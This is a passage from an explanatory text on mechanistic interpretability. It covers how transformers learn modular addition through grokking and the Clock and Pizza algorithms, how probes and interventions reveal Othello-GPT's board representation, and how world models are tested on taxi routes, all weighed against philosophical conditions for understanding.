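Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, followed up this clue in a simpler network, a one-layer transformer. They used a modulus of 113, trained on 30% of the pairs (about 3,800), and kept the other 8,900 or so for testing. The network soon got every training pair right. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights and worked out how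 the network calculated its answers.

### Adding by rotation

The network turns each number into a rotation and adds the rotations. A 12-hour clock shows how this works:

1. Each number becomes a turn from the top of the clock. One hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents a turn by its cosine and sine, which are about (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. The two turns add up to 450°, which is one full circle plus 90°.
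3. Every possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its own turn and the total. The answer 3 stands at 90°, so its score is cos 0° = 1. The answers 2 and 4 are 30° away and score 0.87, while 9 is on the opposite side and scores −1. The highest score wins.

The network can't add angles directly in the second step because it has only their cosines and sines. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

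cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 300° and 150°, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°. No step computes a remainder, because a full turn returns to the starting point.

For numbers a and b, a possible answer c and a modulus m, the score is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/m)

where k, the frequency, is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on winds around the circle before it returns to the start. An ordinary clock has k = 1.

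One frequency is not enough when m is 113. Neighbouring numbers on the circle are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998, and a tiny error could put it ahead. Changing k doesn't help, because it only rearranges the numbers. When k is 14, numbers that differ by 8 become neighbours, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. When k is 35, the same answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 0.99 and 0.96 at these two frequencies, but its score is negative when k is 52.

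The main network in the experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the total would be 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for an answer off by 8.

### Evidence for the algorithm

Much of the evidence comes from Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. The network scores each possible answer for every pair of inputs, so each answer has a 113 × 113 grid of scores. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of five cosines, each with a different frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores. The weights that encode the input numbers have only six non-negligible frequencies, including these five.

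A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers intervened on the network and measured the effect on the loss, the error that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, whereas removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. They also looked at the last hidden layer, where the algorithm should use ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a program that gives every answer the same probability.

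This is much better evidence than a test score alone because it identifies the internal model and shows that the answers depend on it, as Freeborn's derivation condition requires. Four more runs with different random starting weights produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, though the specific frequencies differed.

Freeborn trained his own network to illustrate the change. He also used a modulus of 113, but his transformer had two layers and was trained on 60% of the pairs. His inputs had no equals sign, so he read the answer at the position of the second number. As in the earlier experiments, accuracy on the withheld pairs stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. This delay is slightly surprising, because Nanda and colleagues found that one-layer networks generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs. The delay probably has to do with other features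 of Freeborn's set-up. His accuracy curves have sharp spikes, which he links to slingshots, a kind of training instability that Nanda and colleagues also saw in two-layer networks.

The larger training set also makes the test a little easier. A network that stored its training pairs and learned only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter would get about 60% of the withheld pairs right in Freeborn's set-up, and about 30% in the earlier one. Near-perfect accuracy still rules out this shortcut.

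Freeborn presents the Fourier spectrum of his network's scores as strong evidence that the network had a model of modular addition. The spectrum is concentrated on a small part of the grid of possible waves, as one would expect if the scores depend only on a + b. But a complete look-up table of correct answers would also have a concentrated spectrum, with all its weight on 113 of the 12,769 possible waves. The spectrum describes only the network's outputs, which a table could reproduce. The rotation algorithm differs in using only a handful of those 113 waves, but Freeborn gives no figures for how many his network uses and does not test the effect of removing frequencies. His best evidence against a stored table is that the network was never given the answers to 40% of the sums. For the mechanism, he relies on Nanda and colleagues.

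### What happens before the jump

Grokking looks like a sudden insight, but the algorithm develops gradually. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they went back to earlier stages of training, removed those frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. A network that relied on stored answers would hardly suffer from this, while one that relied on rotation would do badly. They found three phases:

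| Passes through the training data | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs and doesn't use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation algorithm forms, and removing the frequencies does more and more harm, but the loss on withheld pairs stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade, and the loss on withheld pairs suddenly drops |

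The network therefore formed the rule gradually, and its results on new sums jumped well after that, when it lost its stored answers. During the second phase, it resembled the person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who commonly misapplies it. It had a partly formed model of modular addition, but the memorised answers interfered with its results on new sums. An investigator could already improve those results by deleting everything except the five frequencies. This doesn't meet Freeborn's conditions, because the agent system has to derive the answer by itself.

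### Measuring the fall in complexity

Freeborn's account implies that the network's description should become shorter as it moves from a table to a rule. Counting weights can't reveal this change, because their number stays fixed. The one-layer network has more than 200,000 weights, which at 32 bits each take up about 7 million bits, some 80 times the length of the full table of answers. It had ample room to memorise its training data and did so, unlike the torus network, which was too small to store its training values.

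Nanda and colleagues used two indirect measures of how much of this capacity the network was using. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly in the second phase and sharply in the third. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for the strengths of the different frequencies in the weights. It rose sharply in the third phase, which means a few frequencies came to dominate.

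Neither measure counts bits, but another test in the paper allows a more direct estimate. The test replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did slightly better than the network. The five frequencies and their weightings fit into about 200 bits. Even with the formula added, the total is a tiny fraction of 87,000 bits. However, this estimate is for the function the network computes, and the weights that compute it may be much less tidy.

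According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. They have still done this most completely for grokking. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

### The role of weight decay

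In these experiments, weight decay was the main reason the network kept changing after it got every training pair right. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the shrinking. Memorising takes more weight for every extra pair, whereas the rotation algorithm takes the same amount for any number of pairs. With enough pairs, the algorithm gets them all right with less weight than memorising would, so weight decay favours it.

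Several results support this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues switched weight decay off, their one-layer network never generalised and showed no sign of forming the algorithm. Weaker weight decay made grokking slower. With a modulus of 53, the whole table has only 2,809 entries and is easier to memorise. The usual weight decay was not enough to make the network generalise in this case, but five times as much was. With a modulus of 401, a network trained on 30% of the table saw about 48,000 pairs and learned the rule straight away.

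Varma and colleagues developed the same idea into a theory in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they used it to predict two new effects and then observed both. One was ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule loses it after further training on too few examples. The other was semi-grokking, a late jump to an accuracy well below 100%. These results support the theory more strongly than a good fit to known results would, because the predictions could easily have been wrong.

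Networks can generalise without weight decay, contrary to Freeborn's claim that without it the system remains in the memorisation regime indefinitely. He cites Power and colleagues, but their famous division run used no weight decay and still generalised. They did find that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues also obtained grokking with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but not with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They suspect that slingshots have a similar effect in runs without weight decay. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that some pressure towards simpler solutions helps a great deal and that weight decay is a dependable way to supply it.

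The target also has to contain a regularity that the network can find, which Freeborn lists as a second condition. He conjectures that giving each number its own symbol also helped. Power and colleagues' networks did not generalise on the operation x³ + xy² + y, modulo 97, within the training limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. The operation has a short formula, so the table contains a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but training did not find it.

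The delay itself is not a sign of understanding. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task where Power and colleagues had found it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that researchers soon found grokking in ordinary networks, after some had suspected that only transformers grok. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression, the fitting of straight lines to data. Conversely, the network with a modulus of 401 learned the same kind of rule without any delay. Grokking is useful to researchers because memorising and generalising happen at different times, so they can study each one separately.

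### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks that give the same answers may calculate them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two algorithms. The Clock is the rotation algorithm. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of half past one. The midpoint between 10 and 5 lies in the opposite direction, half past seven, and closer to the centre. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the clock face into slices. The network can find the answer by determining which line the midpoint is on.

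The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the exact centre, where all the lines meet. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, 8 and 10, but the same midpoint. The formula for the score reflects this:

|cos(πk(a − b)/m)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/m)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the gap between a and b, which has nothing to do with the answer. This first factor is 0.97 for the pair (1, 2), 0.26 for (10, 5) and zero for opposite numbers. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to opposite.

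Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. It got 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six. A Clock network needed only three circles to get 100%.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design, especially its attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much information to take from each position in the input. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do if it varies with the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in advance, the network used the Pizza, which needs only absolute values. They told the two apart with a measure that is 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on the gap between a and b, and 1 if the gap makes no difference. Their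 typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and their typical Clock network 0.85.

The Clock and the Pizza may not be the most common solutions. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks met a strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for later work.

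In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the units that respond to the same frequency, and examined the inputs to each group together. In both networks the inputs formed the same flat disc, as expected from the Pizza, and the units responded most strongly when a and b were close together. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

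They also draw on earlier work by McCracken and colleagues, who argue that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. For example, 11 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the frequencies leave only one.

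This seriously challenges the claim that the two networks use different algorithms, as well as some details of Nanda and colleagues' account. But it doesn't by itself explain away the difference in the final scores, because two networks can share an early representation and process it differently afterwards. All sides agree that many of these networks place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies.

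### Whether the networks understand equally well

Suppose the Clock and the Pizza really are different. On an ability-based account, two networks that answer all 3,481 sums correctly understand modular addition equally well. Freeborn's conditions lead to nearly the same conclusion, because both networks have an internal model that tracks the sum and derive the right answer from it on pairs left out of training.

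There is still some reason to rank the Clock higher. It maps every pair with the same sum to the same point, so its internal states keep only the information that matters. The Pizza's states also depend on the gap between the numbers, which is irrelevant. This makes it more sensitive to noise when the numbers are nearly opposite, even if its extra circles prevent actual mistakes. Since Freeborn allows understanding to come in degrees, he could say that the Clock network understands slightly better. But the two networks differ much less from each other than either does from a stored table. Two people can add 38 and 47 by different methods, one in columns and the other by rounding, and we would normally say that both understand addition.

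Both networks have a narrow understanding. Neither can compute 110 + 5 with a modulus of 100, because neither has an input for the modulus. The version of EQUATION with 9.8 fixed in its code was limited in the same way, and could not calculate the answer to the question about the Moon. Freeborn likewise says that nothing in his experiment suggests a general grasp of arithmetic.

It isn't even obvious that a network of this kind is adding. Power and colleagues point out that when a network is given only arbitrary symbols, addition with one modulus can be indistinguishable from multiplication with another. Take multiplication with a modulus of 5, leaving out zero. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the remainders of 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, so multiplying them amounts to adding the exponents with a modulus of 4. For instance, 2 × 4 is 2¹ × 2², which is 2³ and leaves a remainder of 3. Likewise, if someone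 relabelled the symbols of a network trained to add with a modulus of 112, the same weights would multiply nonzero numbers with a modulus of 113. The network is a model of addition only given a bridge principle that fixes which symbol stands for which number.

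## Othello: does a network trained on moves represent the board?

The networks for modular addition received the two numbers that determine the answer. Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, receives only the list of moves so far, although the discs on the board determine which moves are legal. The target system is the game, and the property of interest is which moves are legal. If the network predicts legal moves well, does it do so by representing the board?

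In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 8 × 8 tiles. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the discs on C5 and E5 trap the white disc between them, so D5 turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6.

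*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying variants of the game, defines a game by a starting board B₀, an update rule U and a validation rule V. The board after k moves is

Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁)

where mₖ is the latest move, and the set of legal next moves is V(Bₖ). A conventional program would follow this definition directly, keeping a board in memory and updating it after every move.

### Legal moves without a board

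In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 tiles on which a player can place a disc had its own symbol, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. The network never received a board or the rules. Because the moves were random, it could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

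On games left out of training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on championship games between human players, made an illegal prediction 5.17% of the time. It had far less training data, since the championship collection held only about 140,000 games. The amount of data made a large difference in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), where seven language models had error rates below 0.1% when trained on the full set of random games, but between 34% and 77% when trained on only 2,000 of them.

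To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained the network again on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. Black has four possible first moves, so this withheld a quarter of the game tree. The error rate on unseen games was only 0.02%. Different openings can lead to the same board, so not every position in the withheld games was new, but the move sequences were. The network is also too small to store its training games. A plain list of 20 million games of up to 60 moves takes about 7 billion bits, whereas the network's 25 million weights take about 800 million at 32 bits per weight.

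These results rule out the possibility that the network only memorised games, but they don't rule out every shortcut. For example, a network can learn that an occupied tile is never a legal move without tracking the discs' colours.

### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board by training probes on the network's internal states. They ran the network on many partial games and recorded the 512 numbers that a layer produced at the latest move. A simple program can work out the board from the moves, so they could label each recording with the correct state of every tile. Each probe learned to classify one tile as black, white or empty, while the network's weights stayed fixed. They trained the probes on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest.

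They tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the recorded numbers, and nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of units. As a control, they also trained both kinds on a copy of the network with random weights, because even a random network's internal states carry some information about the moves, and a powerful enough probe could by itself compute the board from that information. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached in any layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time.

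| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% means about one wrong tile per board. The same kind of probe got about 16 tiles wrong on the random network, so the probe was not computing the board by itself. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

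### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. Their new linear probes classified each tile as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly, compared with at most 75% with colour labels.

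A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc. Let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × s

A linear probe can read m directly if the network encodes it, but it can't multiply m by s to get a disc's colour, because it only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, which is probably how the earlier probes recovered the colours. Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the game, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

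Nanda and colleagues take this as a general warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Anyone who had insisted on a linear probe and on the seemingly obvious labels, black and white, would have concluded that the network hardly represented the board.

### Changing the board inside the network

A successful probe shows that information about the board is present, but not that the network uses it. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can read the board even from a network with one layer, but only deeper networks use that information to choose their moves. Li and colleagues tested for use by changing the encoded board while leaving the list of moves alone:

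1. Run the network on a partial game and read the encoded board with the probes.
2. Choose one tile and a new state for it. This defines an altered board.
3. Adjust the internal state at the latest move until the probe's answer matches the altered board. Each small adjustment is x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the internal state, α is the step size and L measures how far the probe's answer is from the altered board.
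4. Let the network compute its next layer, and make the same kind of adjustment there, because later layers also draw on unaltered information. Continue to the last layer.
5. If the altered board has N legal moves, compare them with the N moves that the network ranks highest. Count an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out.

Suppose the only move so far is C5, and an experimenter changes the encoded state of D5 from black back to white. This changes White's legal moves from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can reach the altered board, because opening with C5 always turns D5 black. We would not expect a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow C5 to drop C6 or add B5.

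Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests with boards that a game can reach and 1,000 with boards that no game can reach. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per reachable board and 0.06 per unreachable board. When they compared its unaltered predictions with the altered boards, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. The unreachable boards are better evidence because no training game could have shown the network which moves are legal on them.

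The simpler method of Nanda and colleagues makes it unlikely that the repeated adjustments themselves supply the right answers. To change a tile from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of one fixed direction, taken from the linear probe, to the internal state in each layer. This produced 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Removing a disc in the same way produced 0.02 errors. The direction for a given tile and layer is the same in every position, but the moves that become legal differ from one position to the next. The direction therefore can't contain the new legal moves, so the network has to derive them from the rest of the encoded board.

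Li and colleagues also used interventions to find out which tiles affect a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the tiles that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good moves.

### The objection that structural matches come too cheaply

Probes and interventions both depend on a map between internal states and boards, and the researcher chooses which kinds of map to allow. The barium example, in which someone pairs a machine's states with the stages of radioactive decay, showed how easy it is to invent a map after the fact. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among its parts.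 Newman said that any collection of things has any given structure, as long as it contains the right number of things.

For example, we can pair each tile of an Othello board with one of 64 pebbles in a bag, and call two pebbles "neighbours" whenever their tiles are neighbours. In general, if R is a relation among the tiles and f maps each tile to its pebble, we can define a relation S among the pebbles so that S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds. The pairing preserves the structure of the board because we defined S that way, so claiming that the bag contains a board amounts to claiming that it contains 64 pebbles. To make a more informative claim, we would have to pick out a relation among the pebbles independently of the board, such as touching one another.

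*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions don't fully answer Newman's objection, even though researchers can't simply decide what a network will do after they change its internal state. The paper examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher applies an invertible map to an internal state, replaces the part that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables with the same part of the state produced by another input, and reverses the map. The network then finishes its calculation. If its output matches what the algorithm gives after the corresponding replacement, the match counts as evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

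Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that every layer has states that lead to each possible output. The map can then identify the input from the internal state, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose a new state that makes the network give that answer. The test can therefore succeed because the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

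They also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". Language models with random weights cannot do this, yet flexible maps matched them perfectly to an algorithm that can. Trained models that were too small to learn the task also matched the algorithm to some extent. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence if the researcher has searched through enough complicated maps.

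#### Limits on the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's own. A linear probe also looks for information in a form that the network can readily use, since each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives.

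However, Sutter and colleagues point out that some networks do encode information nonlinearly. The dilemma in their title is that a linear limit may miss part of what the network represents, while removing the limit makes a match meaningless. They know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

Whether an encoding is linear can also depend on how we describe the target. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit holding the square of the distance between two objects. The unit encodes squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly, but it encodes distance nonlinearly. Similarly, the Othello network's encoding of the board is linear if pieces are described as "mine" and "yours" but nonlinear if they are described as black and white. Limiting probes to linear ones is therefore useful only if researchers try more than one sensible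 description of the target.

#### Control tasks

Another way to check a probe is to find out how much it can learn without the network's help. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A network trained on language has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

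selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to the control task. It gives each word one fixed label, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A probe does best on the control task by memorising the labels of known words and guessing the most common label for new ones. Its success is therefore a poor guide to whether it could work out a real grammatical category by itself.

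The random network in the Othello experiments is a more direct control, since it is probed for the same property on the same boards. This control would also have revealed the problem with the flexible maps in the sentence task, which worked perfectly on random networks. The Othello probes pass this check, with an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the random one.

#### Generalisation

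A map that encodes the answers for particular inputs should fail on inputs of a new kind. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this when a map they trained on sentences with one set of names performed poorly on sentences with different names. But their flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on new inputs of a familiar kind is not enough.

Newman's objection is a good reason to be suspicious of a match found by unrestricted search, but it has much less force against a simple map that researchers fixed in advance and then used to predict the effects of changes. The Othello probes are such a map. Researchers trained them on ordinary games, and interventions based on them still worked on boards that no game can reach. The linear directions also worked across many different positions. Together with the random-network control, these results make it very unlikely that the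 map created the match.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can represent the board without computing it as a person would. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take a layer for each move. A game can have 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, and information passes through them once per prediction. The network therefore can't apply the update rule U move by move from the start of the game, although it encodes which discs have just changed colour.

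OthelloGPT seems to work out the state of the board using many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Lin and colleagues had found in an early layer. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, one unit shifts the encoded states of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a disc on A4 can trap discs along its row. But if A4 was legal only because it trapped discs in column A, nothing in row 4 has changed colour, and other units have to correct the mistake. The rule covers only one stretch of one row, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere.

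Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network such rules can explain. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the unit's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-explained units with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the same units.

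They then tested particular rules. If a move is legal because of a diagonal in one position and because of a row in another, removing the units for the diagonal should harm the prediction much more in the first position than in the second. For the 48 tiles outside the central 4 × 4 square, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where the removed rule applied, compared with 0.8% of the comparison positions. This supports the rules that the trees describe. But the probability usually didn't fall that far even where the removed rule applied, so the network must have other ways of predicting the move.

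Some researchers conclude that Othello-GPT has a bag of heuristics, or many independent rules of thumb, rather than one short algorithm. Whether this counts against a world model depends on which part of the task the heuristics perform, computing the board or checking that a move is legal. The validation rule V, which checks legality, is naturally a collection of local patterns. A move is legal if the tile is empty and, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of opposing discs runs from it to one of the player's own. There are only about a thousand such patterns on the whole board, and a network that checked them all would follow V exactly. Local rules are less adequate for computing the board, because some of them are only usually right.

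The rules also connect moves to predictions through an encoded board. Early layers contribute to this board, later layers use it, and changing it changes the predictions. This intermediate board separates Othello-GPT from a loose collection of cues. It lets many different sequences of moves affect the later layers through the same 64 tiles.

The network may sometimes predict legal moves without using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where probes read the whole board correctly with the first layer where the predicted legal moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Few tiles are empty by then, and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But changing the encoded board in late positions still changed the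 predicted moves as intended, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the change. The network therefore probably uses both the board and simpler cues at this stage.

### Later work on Othello and chess

To get evidence that does not depend on probes, Yuan and Søgaard compared the internal states of different Othello networks. They found that a linear map could closely align these states, in some cases without any examples of matching states. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the probe results. The alignment shows that different designs arrive at similar internal structures. But they used the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the move prediction, so two networks might agree there just because they predict the same legal moves.

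Their networks also did worse when they had to produce two moves at a time. With the full set of random games, the error rate rose from below 0.1% for one move to between 3% and 6% for two. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal, the error rate for two would be about 0.2%. So a network that predicts single moves well may not be able to continue a game reliably.

Training may also leave gaps in the network's representation of the board. Two boards can have different discs but the same legal moves, and telling them apart doesn't help a network predict the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studies tiles that don't affect the next move and gives two reasons why a network represents them. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something now because it helps with later predictions. The other is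 that the same weights also handle positions in which the tile does matter. Both reasons are indirect, which fits earlier findings that Othello-GPT's world model is fragile for boards with the same legal moves. Tests that compare different sequences of moves can expose this weakness. The next section describes such tests for a network that gives taxi directions.

Testing on random games may also miss errors that rarely arise by chance. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests this in chess, using opponents designed to steer the game into positions where a network makes an illegal move. The researchers tried five such opponents against 24 networks, starting from 1,000 different ten-move openings. For most networks, at least one opponent succeeded in nearly every game. The researchers conclude that the networks' world models are not sound, meaning they don't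 fully agree with the rules of chess. Othello has simpler rules, so these results don't show how often Othello-GPT would fail. But they do show that an opponent can lead a network that rarely makes illegal moves in ordinary games into making one almost every time.

Other chess research suggests that networks can represent more than the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. Its network represents the best moves for later turns, and in some positions its output depends heavily on these representations. Unlike Othello-GPT, Leela receives the board directly, which reduces the need to reconstruct the current position, and learns to choose good moves, which makes looking ahead more useful.

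### Othello-GPT and the four conditions

Whether Othello-GPT meets Freeborn's conditions depends on the property of interest. For legal moves, the agent system is the network and the fixed steps that turn tile names into numbers and the network's scores into a move. These steps run automatically and nobody adjusts them to improve a particular answer, so they are acceptable bridge principles. They also connect the symbols to tiles, since the network has no other contact with a board.

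The internal model is clearly adequate for predicting a legal move in a random game, where the network's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves. This error rate slightly overstates the model's adequacy, because a network could get its top prediction right and still be wrong about the other legal moves. The network also made few errors in the intervention experiments, which tested its predictions against the whole set of legal moves. But the model may be less adequate against an opponent who is looking for its mistakes.

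The evidence for tracking is also good. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as an example of a network that tracks a changing state of affairs, since one move can alter many tiles at once. The network still performed well when researchers withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, and its predictions changed correctly when they changed the encoded board. It is less certain that its predictions always stay the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the moves leading to the same board.

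The network derives legal moves without an investigator's help, and the interventions show that it uses the encoded board to do so. It therefore has a considerable but incomplete understanding of which moves are legal, and that understanding relies on a patchwork of rules.

By Freeborn's definition, Othello-GPT uses its model of the board to understand legality, but it doesn't understand the colour of the disc on D5, for the same reason that the torus network doesn't understand its target property without marching cubes. Othello-GPT encodes the disc's colour, but only the researchers' probe reads it out.

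## Taxi routes: good directions from an impossible street map

Most of the tests on Othello-GPT checked one move at a time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a network can pass such tests while getting the structure of its target badly wrong. The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and examined the networks' predictions over long series of turns. The target system is Manhattan's streets, and the property is which intersections the streets connect.

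The researchers used a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example lists an origin, a destination, the compass direction of every turn, such as N or SW, and a marker for the end of the ride. No intersection has two exits in the same direction, so the directions determine the route. The network never receives the map and only learns to predict the next item in the list. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of route:

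- **Shortest routes.** These 2.9 million examples give the shortest route between the pick-up and drop-off points of real rides from 2014. The network has 89 million parameters.
- **Noisy shortest routes.** The researchers randomly lengthened the streets, as traffic might, and found the shortest routes again. This gave 31 million examples for a network with 1.5 billion parameters.
- **Random walks.** Each of these 91 million routes starts at a random intersection and takes random turns, and its destination is wherever it ends. This network also has 1.5 billion parameters.

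All three networks did well on ordinary tests. For pairs of origins and destinations not seen in training, they produced legal routes 96–99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal almost every time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their internal states 91–99% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

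### The Myhill–Nerode test

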